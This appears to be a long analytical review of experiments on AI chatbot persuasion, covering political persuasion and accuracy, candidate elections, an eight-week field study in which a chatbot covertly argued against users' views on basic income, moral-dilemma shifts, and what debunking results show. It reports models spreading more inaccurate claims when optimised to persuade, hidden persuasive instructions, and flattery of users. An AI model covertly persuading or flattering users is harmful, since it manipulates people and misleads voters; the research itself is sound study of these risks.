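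Most of the claims were accurate, with an average score of 77 out of 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent did. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the downloadable models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them detectably more persuasive.

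Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and tailoring. The last two rows follow from the two above them:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on agreement, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
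| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | about 5 | about 16 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 1 | about 7 |

Nobody told these models to lie, but a model that has to produce 22 claims in nine minutes may run out of well-established ones. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may be avoidable, since telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims barely weakened its debunking. But a campaign that trains a model only to persuade has no reason to add that instruction, so it will probably spread more falsehoods even if it doesn't intend to.

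### Conversations about candidates

People usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies. In the *Nature* paper *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions of candidates before elections in three countries. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and measured preference on a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other).

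In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to a model with instructions to avoid facts and evidence. The table shows how far apart the two groups of participants ended up, after adjusting for their starting preferences, and how far apart the two models were in accuracy:

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference | Gap when the model avoided facts | Gap in accuracy, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
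| United States, 2024 (Harris or Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | 22.5 |
| Canada, 2025 (Carney or Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | about 2 |
| Poland, 2025 (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | about 6 |

These gaps are between people whom the models pushed in opposite directions, so if both models were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap. The American effect was still roughly four times that of traditional campaign advertising in 2016 and 2020, according to Science in Poland. Yet in the paper's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee doubted that two or three points on a 100-point scale would matter in a national election full of competing messages.

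Models moved people much further on a less familiar question. Lin and colleagues also studied a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views on it, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case against. This fits earlier research in which information changed voters' minds more when it was about candidates they knew little about.

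In the American experiment, pro-Trump models increased the share of people who said they would vote for Trump by 1.4 percentage points, and pro-Harris models increased the share who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 points. The models also made their candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote at all. Whether such chats also change what people do is a separate question.

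The models that argued for Trump, Poilievre and Nawrocki, the more right-wing candidate in each race, made less accurate claims than the models that argued for the opposing candidates. The researchers checked the American result with 12 other models, and in each case the pro-Trump replies were less accurate. But accuracy did not detectably differ between models arguing for the psychedelics measure and models arguing against it.

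The accuracy scores came from another AI model, which could itself have been politically biased. Its ratings of news articles closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Lin and colleagues also showed 80 of its evaluations to a panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with each one. But the scores measure more than factual errors. The model gave a zero to a paragraph praising Harris and to one praising Trump, partly because each was heavily biased. Another referee had asked whether the claim that Trump managed the pandemic well, for example, is a checkable fact or an opinion. Some of the 22.5-point gap may therefore reflect one-sided praise.

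The difference appeared even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In a comment that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai conclude that AI persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'".

A chatbot can also lean one way when no campaign has chosen its side, which matters for conditional trust. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 British adults either talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, or record their own views without an AI. Opinions shifted toward whichever position the model was instructed to hold, and shifted further when that position was pro-feminist. They also shifted in the pro-feminist direction when the model had no instructions to take a side. The model flattered nearly everyone, but flattery was not associated with how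 far opinions moved.

### Reasons or the look of evidence

People draw opposite lessons from the finding that factual claims persuade. The hopeful lesson is that voters respond to reasons. Voters in these experiments moved toward candidates and policies they had opposed, although many political scientists had expected partisans to reject unwelcome facts. When Lin and colleagues kept the models from using facts, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. Hackenburg and colleagues also connect their results to theories in which voters treat new information roughly as evidence.

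The darker reading is that voters respond to whatever looks like evidence. According to a subheading in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, AIs are "equally persuasive when they're ...". If a made-up crime statistic sways someone as much as a real one, that person is responding to its form and apparent relevance, and would have been swayed whichever side it supported.

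In the *Science* paper's most direct test of this, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Persuasion was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so participants received nearly the same mix of claims in both versions. The similar results therefore show little about whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

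The comparison across all conditions is also weaker evidence than it appears. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. They think the falsehoods were probably a byproduct of producing so much information. The most persuasive combination contained many more false claims than the average condition, but also about three times as many accurate ones. Someone who spotted and ignored every falsehood would still have received much more support for the model's side than in the average condition.

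The American election experiment is weak evidence that accuracy helps persuasion. The gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups was somewhat wider among people who initially favored Trump. Since the models mostly changed the minds of people on the other side, this suggests that the more accurate pro-Harris model was better at winning over opponents. But the two models also argued for different candidates to different audiences, and either difference could explain the result. The referee who doubted the size of the effects noted that accuracy did not correlate with persuasive success, and suggested adding or removing misinformation to test whether it affects persuasion.

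Neither paper includes a strong test of that kind, which would keep the number, style and relevance of a model's claims the same and vary only whether they were true. The political experiments show that taking facts away makes models less persuasive, which counts against the idea that fluency or flattery fully explains why they persuade. But these experiments provide almost no evidence on whether listeners can tell true claims from false ones. Jones and colleagues tested this with quiz questions and found that models were only slightly more persuasive when they were right. The evidence favors a version of the darker reading, in which people respond to what a model claims but mostly take the claims on trust.

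Taking these claims on trust is not necessarily foolish. A listener has little chance to check a dozen statistics in nine minutes, and about four in five of the claims in the British conversations were accurate. People also take some account of who is speaking. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model becomes less persuasive when people see it as politically biased. The larger problem is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. David Rand, a senior researcher on both papers, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

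### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation in which a model would try to persuade them. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people used a chatbot for their own purposes, and it covertly tried to persuade them.

The researchers built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had grown used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

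- For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per session.
- The second group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

The treatment lasted eight weeks, and participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have fixed opinions about it and because it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or AI. They expected these features to make persuasion easier.

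The covert arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the open chat. They shifted votes on a hypothetical ballot by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent had encountered the subject, but the chatbot had still raised it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

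The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the tenfold difference. Being in the first group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the covert arguments affected only people who received them, their average effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the effect of the open chat, so rarity accounts for a factor of about two and something else accounts for a factor of about five.

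Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation in the covert group and 212 in the open chat. Having more persuasive conversations did not seem to increase the effect either. The third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings to mention basic income had more than twice as many of these conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

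The models could persuade people. Earlier in the study, the researchers gave the chatbot similar instructions to present social media favorably and paid participants to discuss social media with it. Participants' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect for basic income. Asking people to discuss the subject, which guaranteed a real conversation about it, evidently made a large difference.

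A company could get a larger effect by having its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even these restrained instructions made people slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. Still, the experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

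The field experiment is consistent with the laboratory results, since an open chat had a large effect on people from the same group of users. But such chats are rare in everyday use. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

### How long changed views last

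In the first British experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the original persuasive effect remained a month after participants' conversations with GPT-4o.

The evidence that the effect lasted among American voters is weaker than it first appears. Lin and colleagues contacted them again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained. They got this figure by checking whether the people whose ratings had moved most after the chat were still the furthest from their first rating. But suppose someone with a steady preference of 60 carelessly answers 50 before the chat, then 60 after it and again a month later. The change will seem to have lasted completely, although the chat did nothing. Adjusting for the first rating, as the researchers did, doesn't fully remove this problem.

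Comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly avoids this problem. By that comparison, about 26 percent of the effect on candidate preference remained, too little to distinguish from zero. The pro-Harris group was still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the researchers found no lasting difference in intentions to vote for Trump.

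Accurate information can also have a lasting effect on beliefs about a subject central to people's politics. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues studied 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 presidential election. Brief corrections had mostly failed to restore such voters' confidence in elections. The researchers instead gave half the participants a course of about 24 short lessons on subjects such as how officials keep track of ballots and whether noncitizens voted in 2020. The others took a similar course on the three branches of government.

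An AI tutor answered questions about the lessons, but no chatbot argued with anyone, so this was not an experiment in AI persuasion. The course rebutted false claims by both Democrats and Republicans, with evidence that participants could check. Participants earned bonuses for learning the facts, and the researchers made clear to them that changing their beliefs would earn them nothing.

On a 100-point scale, the course on elections raised confidence in American elections by 9.6 points more than the other course did, and confidence in the 2020 result by 10.9 points more. The effects were about 15 points among people who started below the midpoint. Among people who took the course on elections, but not among those who took the other course, those who did best on the final test tended to gain the most confidence. This fits the idea that learning the facts changed their minds, though people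 who were already more open to the lessons may have learned more from them.

Two weeks later, the effects on the whole group were 3.6 and 3.4 points, about a third of their original size. These are cautious estimates, because the researchers assumed that anyone who didn't return had gone back to their old view. Donald Trump had won the election in the meantime, and confidence had risen slightly among those who took the other course, which narrowed the difference. The participants had agreed to a long paid course, so other Republicans might be harder to persuade.

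The political effects seem to fade faster than some of the debunking effects:

| Study | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: British political issues | one month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues: American candidates | more than a month | about 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Velez and colleagues: chats about social media | three weeks | about 60% |
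| Stagnaro and colleagues: lessons on elections | two weeks | about a third |
| Rabb and colleagues: antisemitic conspiracy theories | about five weeks | about half |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024: conspiracy theories | two months | nearly all |

The table can't show why, because these studies differ in too many ways. One possibility is that people hear the other side of a political argument again within days, whereas few people come across new arguments that the moon landing was staged. Another is that people forget the details that persuaded them.

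How long a change lasts is also a poor sign of whether people had good reasons for it. The Republicans learned accurate, checkable facts, and about a third of the effect remained after two weeks. The British participants heard a one-sided argument that often included some false claims, and a similar share of the effect remained after a month. To find out whether true arguments outlast false ones, researchers would have to persuade people of falsehoods and leave those beliefs uncorrected for weeks.

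## Moral judgments pushed in opposite directions

In quiz experiments, researchers know the right answers, so they can tell when an AI has moved people away from the truth. Moral questions have no agreed answers, but researchers can have a chatbot argue for one answer with one group of people and an incompatible answer with a similar group. If it persuades both groups, at least one has ended up with a wrong answer, even if nobody can say which.

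### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ran an experiment of this kind in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They had asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, flipping a switch sends the trolley down a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

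Most people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing the stranger. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports how people judged the bridge version when they knew the advice came from ChatGPT. Of those who read an argument for the sacrifice, 63 percent thought pushing was right, compared with 25 percent of those who read an argument against it. Whichever answer is correct, most people in one of the groups were wrong.

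The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. People may remember advice better when they have followed it, which would exaggerate its influence. Every participant also received advice, so the experiment can't show how far each argument changed people's judgments. Four in five said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

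*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) later found a similar influence in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, but some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were resistant to both.

### Measuring two moral leanings

A yes-or-no answer to a dilemma doesn't show why a person gave it. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger may care a great deal about saving lives, or may be untroubled by killing. Psychologists therefore try to measure two tendencies separately. The deontological tendency is to reject harmful acts whatever they achieve, and the utilitarian tendency is to choose whatever has the best consequences overall.

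*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) explains the method, called process dissociation, with a dilemma about a car accident. A young mother carrying a child trips and falls in front of your car. You can't stop in time, and if you swerve you will hit an old lady. A rule against harming people forbids swerving, but counting lives favors it. In a second version, a group of children stands where the old lady was, so both the rule and the count of lives favor not swerving.

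The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U. When they don't, they reject the harm on principle with probability D, and otherwise they accept it. This gives two equations:

- Share of harms rejected when the leanings agree = U + (1 − U) × D
- Share of harms rejected when the leanings conflict = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U. Dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

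Suppose two people each reject the harm in three of ten conflicting dilemmas. The first rejects it in nine of the ten dilemmas where the leanings agree, so U is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and D is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The second rejects it in five of those ten, so U is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and D is 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. The two would look identical on the conflicting dilemmas alone, although the second cares less about both rules and consequences.

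The accuracy of the scores depends on the researchers' assumptions about what each leaning implies. In *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, for example, 78.5 percent of participants approved of an abortion in a dilemma where both leanings were supposed to lead people to reject it.

### Two models with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether people pick up a model's moral principles by talking to it. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences.

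In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas once more without a model. The average scores below are in standard deviations, and zero is the average across all participants and all three sessions:

| Model and leaning | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
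|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model: rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based model: consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based model: rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based model: consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model strengthened the leaning it promoted by almost the same amount, 0.83 and 0.84 standard deviations, and neither significantly changed the other leaning. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in their leaning toward rules and d = 0.98 in their leaning toward consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The difference in the leaning toward rules had shrunk by about two-fifths, more than the "only slight decay" reported in the abstract.

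The experiment had no control group that judged the dilemmas at every session without a model. Any effect of answering the same questions repeatedly should be similar in both groups, so this matters little when comparing them, but it makes the separate effect of each model less certain. About a fifth of the people recruited did not complete all three sessions.

A harder problem is that participants judged each dilemma just after discussing it, so they could raise their scores by copying the model's answers. A model that argues strictly from a rule against harm would reject the harm in all 20 dilemmas, and anyone who copied it would get a D of 1 and a U of 0. If the model argued from consequences instead, it would accept the harm only in the ten conflicting dilemmas, and copying it would give a U of 1 and an undefined D, because the formula would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude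 five people across their two experiments whose answers were entirely utilitarian.

Lyu and colleagues conclude from the follow-up that people had internalized the arguments. But the follow-up reused the same dilemmas, so people who only remembered their earlier answers would have produced the same result. New dilemmas would have shown whether people had adopted a principle or only its answers to those 20 dilemmas.

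### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment tested whether the influence extended to topics the models had not discussed. It included 274 Americans, some of whom judged the dilemmas without a model. Compared with those people, participants who talked to the rule-based model leaned more toward rules (d = 0.77) and less toward consequences (d = −0.75). The consequence-based model strengthened the leaning toward consequences (d = 0.67) but barely changed the leaning toward rules.

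Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate 11 new policies, including freedom of abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture to interrogate terrorists. Lyu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimate that the rule-based model, by strengthening people's leaning toward rules, reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction in agreement was 0.52 points, for abortion, and most of the others were between 0.2 and 0.45. The consequence-based model had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

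These estimates don't show how much support for each policy differed between the groups. The researchers randomly assigned the models but couldn't assign the leanings. Religious participants, for example, might reject harm more often in the dilemmas and also oppose abortion, which would make the leaning seem to cause the opposition. The rule-based model also weakened the leaning toward consequences, which could have offset some of the effect on policy views. Comparing average support across the three groups would better test whether talking about dilemmas changes people's political views.

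### A push toward strictness or leniency

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday wrongs instead of life-and-death dilemmas. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a poorly performing relative. In another, a teacher hits a student on the hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

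After rating each scenario, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and secretly tried to change the rating. It raised mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer, if the rating was above 5, and matters such as foreseeable harm if it was below 5. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated the scenarios again about two weeks later.

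| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Push toward leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The push toward strictness raised ratings by 1.25 points at first and 1.48 points at follow-up. The push toward leniency lowered them by 0.50 and 0.67 points. Most people who had judged an act seriously wrong still thought it was.

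The published effect sizes sound much larger. For strictness, they are d = 1.58 right after the chat and 2.27 two weeks later, though the abstract gives the second figure as 2.07. For leniency, they are 0.83 and 1.05. Dividing the raw shifts by the average of the standard deviations before and after, as Costello and colleagues did in *Just the Facts*, gives about 0.99 and 1.02 for strictness and 0.59 and 0.71 for leniency. The effects are still sizable, but the effect on strictness barely grows over the two weeks.

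The ratings moved a little further between the end of the chat and the follow-up two weeks later, but the change was not statistically significant in either direction. According to the abstract, the effect strengthened over this period, but the data are also consistent with an effect that stayed the same or shrank somewhat.

Views about punishment changed less consistently. People whom the chatbot pushed toward leniency did not want significantly less punishment, although someone who comes to see an act as less wrong would usually want a milder penalty. Teng and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot was instructed to change only the ratings of immorality.

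### Whether regression to the mean explains the shifts

The first rating determined which way the chatbot argued, so regression to the mean could look like persuasion. Suppose a student's steady view of the manager's favoritism is 6.5, but the student happens to rate it 7.5 that day. The chatbot argues for leniency because the rating is above 5. Two weeks later, the student has forgotten the first rating and answers 6.5. The one-point drop would look like lasting persuasion even if the chatbot had no effect.

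The average for the neutral chats can't rule this out, because it can stay the same while high ratings fall and low ratings rise.

Teng and colleagues respond by splitting the scenarios from the neutral chats into those that people first rated above 5 and those they rated below 5. Right after the conversations, neither set of neutral ratings had changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot tried to change had moved in the intended directions. The difference from the matched neutral ratings was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, since people rarely forget an answer they gave five minutes earlier.

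The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the persuaded and neutral ratings also narrowed. They do not report the test needed to measure the remaining effect, which would compare the full change from the first rating to the follow-up in both groups of ratings.

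The design also limits what the study can show about opposite views. The chatbot nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, so people who had disagreed about a scenario ended up closer together. The same person could become stricter about one scenario, such as favoritism, and more lenient about another, such as rudeness, but those views are compatible.

Choosing the direction at random would solve both problems. Teng and colleagues did this only for ratings of exactly 5. Lyu and colleagues assigned their models at random regardless of what participants already thought. Their experiment is therefore much better evidence that AI can move similar people toward incompatible answers.

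### A chatbot with no side to argue

A larger study from November 2026 suggests that talking to a chatbot about a moral choice doesn't by itself change the choice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 572 people, who were either decision-makers or advisers. The decision-makers had a chance to win £97 and chose in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Before choosing, some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. The researchers did not tell either kind of adviser what to recommend.

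People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the study could have missed a difference of a few pounds. But participants found the model's advice much more convincing than the human advice (d = 0.91).

One likely reason is that the model went along with what people already wanted. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in the conversations, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It also affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers.

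The shifts that Lyu and Teng measured may therefore depend on someone choosing which way the model argues. However, real donations differ from judgments about imaginary cases, and a model can lean one way without instructions. Frantzi and colleagues found that views on feminism shifted even when GPT-4o was not assigned a side.

### What follows from opposite shifts

The consequence-based model might persuade someone that the driver should swerve into the old lady. If chance had assigned the same person the rule-based model, they would have been persuaded that swerving is wrong. Swerving can't be both right and wrong, so being persuaded is not enough to show that a view is correct.

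Being persuaded of a moral view could still be some evidence for it if correct views were easier to argue for. But without an independent way to check which views are correct, researchers can't tell whether the more persuasive side is correct or just appeals more to people's existing intuitions.

This argument applies to people as well as AI. A student who became a utilitarian after taking a professor's course might have rejected utilitarianism if a different professor had taught it. But with AI, a company can move a very large number of users in the direction it chooses by changing one set of instructions.

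The argument also doesn't show that the view someone has adopted is wrong, or that the reasons they heard were bad. A person who can state those reasons and has weighed them against the reasons on the other side has grounds for the view beyond having been persuaded.

### Whether people learned something from each model

The best reply is that both models may have drawn attention to considerations that people had neglected. A model that argues from consequences can point out that swerving would save two people but kill one, and a model that argues from rules can point out that the old lady is in no danger until the driver turns toward her. Both statements are true, and both seem to matter. People who learn different relevant things can reasonably move in opposite directions.

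Lyu and colleagues' first experiment fits this reply. Each model strengthened one leaning without detectably weakening the other, as if people had added a consideration to the ones they already had. Their second experiment fits it less well, because the rule-based model also lowered people's scores for concern about consequences, although copying that model's answers would lower those scores too.

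Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offer some indirect support. They showed 121 people advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion that would leave less time for family. One adviser started from the person's main value but recommended the opposite of what that value seemed to favor. For example, it might tell someone who values family to take the promotion because the money would help support the family. Participants chose this adviser 40 percent of the time, more often than one that matched both their values and their likely decision. People therefore seem to care about an adviser's reasons as well as its verdict. But the study measured which adviser people would consult, not whether the advice changed their minds.

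Even if the reply is correct, it justifies only people's reasoning, not their conclusions. Each person heard only half of the case, like the reader who sees only the four facts that support a conspiracy theory. Someone who knows this should expect the other half to move them at least part of the way back to their original view.

Removing the reasons is one way to test whether they matter. In their 2025 follow-up, Krügel and colleagues showed 1,269 people the bridge dilemma with ChatGPT's advice, and for some of them cut everything except the recommendation. These are the shares who thought that pushing the stranger was right:

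| Advice from ChatGPT | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push the stranger | 27% | 23% |

The argument made the advice seem more plausible but did not make it more influential. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that relieves them of it, then persuade themselves that the advice made sense. This counts against the idea that people had learned of something they had neglected to consider. But the arguments were short, not very deep, and about a single dilemma, so better arguments might have had more effect.

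Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found the opposite with 165 people in Russia. Participants heard recorded answers to moral dilemmas that they believed came from an AI, and they conformed more when each answer came with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning (d = 0.80). However, the result is hard to interpret because the paper describes its measure of conformity as closeness to answers derived from a control group, even though the AI's answers were meant to oppose that group's.

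A stronger test would have everyone talk to both of Lyu and colleagues' models, half starting with the rule-based one and half with the other. If people weigh the arguments, the two groups should end up with similar views, because both will have heard the same arguments. If people mostly follow whichever model they talked to last, their final views should depend on the order.

Researchers could also ask participants beforehand to list every consideration they think matters in a dilemma. If a model persuades people by raising considerations they had missed, participants who had already listed its main point should change their judgments less than those who hadn't. Researchers could also have a model argue just as fluently from irrelevant details, such as the color of the trolley. If those arguments changed people's judgments as much as the relevant ones did, the reply would fail.

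## What success on settled questions shows about open ones

Nobody can mark an AI's moral advice right or wrong, so people who want to trust it may point to how the AI did on questions with known answers, such as those in the debunking studies. In those studies, the model moved people toward the truth, and a fact-checker found almost no errors in a sample of its claims. But the researchers had chosen both the topics and the side the model would argue.

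### How the assignment built in the right answer

In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to persuade each participant to "stop believing in the conspiracy theory" they had named. They did not ask the model whether the theory was true, and had little need to, because experts had long ago rejected most of the theories people name. In *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, David Rand said many very popular conspiracy theories are "pretty obviously false and yet widely believed".

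The bunking experiments show how much this matters. By the fact-check, 91 percent of the theories in them were false, 2 percent were true and 7 percent were unclear. Suppose 100 people each discuss one of these theories with an AI and adopt whichever side it argues:

| Instruction to the AI | People who end up right | People who end up wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue against the theory | 91 | 2 | 7 |
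| Argue for the theory | 2 | 91 | 7 |

The model has the same knowledge and skill in both rows, but it guides people well in the first and badly in the second. If half the theories had been true, it would have been right half the time under either instruction.

An AI told to debunk a theory will argue against it whether or not the theory is true, so its opposition is no evidence that the theory is false. The facts it offers can still be good evidence, as are the facts showing that the moon landings happened. But a participant who gave up a theory just because the AI opposed it was in effect trusting the researchers to have chosen a topic where the AI's side was right.

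When an AI chooses which side to argue, its choice is informative. If an AI argues against 90 percent of false theories and 10 percent of true ones, its opposition to a theory has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a listener who started at even odds could become 90 percent sure that the theory is false. To measure how informative an AI's choices are, researchers would have to give it a mixture of true and false claims and let it decide which to defend.

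*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test for which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test is closer to everyday use than a study that orders a model to debunk, so it is better evidence about ordinary chatbots. But because the stories were all false, a chatbot that rejected every suspicious-sounding story would also have done well.

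*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) measures how much such a test can overstate a system's reliability. To find which requirements of the EU AI Act a computer can check automatically, the researchers compared automatic verdicts with reference verdicts on test cases. They accepted a requirement as checkable only if the two always agreed. Of the 43 requirements they accepted, 79 percent were checkable. But for 16 of them, the reference verdict was the same in every test case. The procedure was right about all 16, but about only 67 percent of the other 27. Accepting every requirement whose reference verdict varied would have been right 62 percent of the time.

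### From checkable questions to open ones

The inference "it was right where we could check, so trust it where we can't" depends on five premises:

1. On settled questions, the AI usually took the right side.
2. The open question is of the same kind.
3. The AI has the same instructions.
4. The people who build and run it have the same incentives to make it accurate.
5. The AI has evidence of the same quality.

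The debunking studies can't establish the first premise, because the researchers chose which side the model argued. Tests in which a model gives its own answer, such as medical exams, can establish it, but the other four premises still have to hold.

Gordon Pennycook, who helped run the 2024 study, says it has "implications beyond just conspiracy theories", according to an article from USC. That is plausible as a claim about persuasion but harder to defend as a claim about accuracy, because people tend to settle the questions where the evidence is plentiful and points one way. An AI's record on settled questions will therefore usually look better than its record on open ones would, if anyone could measure it. For example, whether NASA staged the moon landings and whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory both sound like questions about a cover-up, but experts still debate the second.

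A chatbot's track record applies only to the same model with the same instructions, and the owner can change those instructions overnight. In September 2026, a new White House chatbot contradicted several of President Trump's claims, including his false claim about the 2020 election. The White House responded that the chatbot would be "updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). An update might not make the chatbot less accurate, but anyone who had already checked its answers would have to check them again.

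In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand said that commercial models seem to give fairly good information but are also meant to produce responses people like. A pleasing falsehood about a settled question can embarrass the company because anyone can look up the answer, but nobody can show that a pleasing answer to an open question is wrong. Training may have the same weakness, because people who rate a model's replies without knowing the correct answer can reward only what sounds right.

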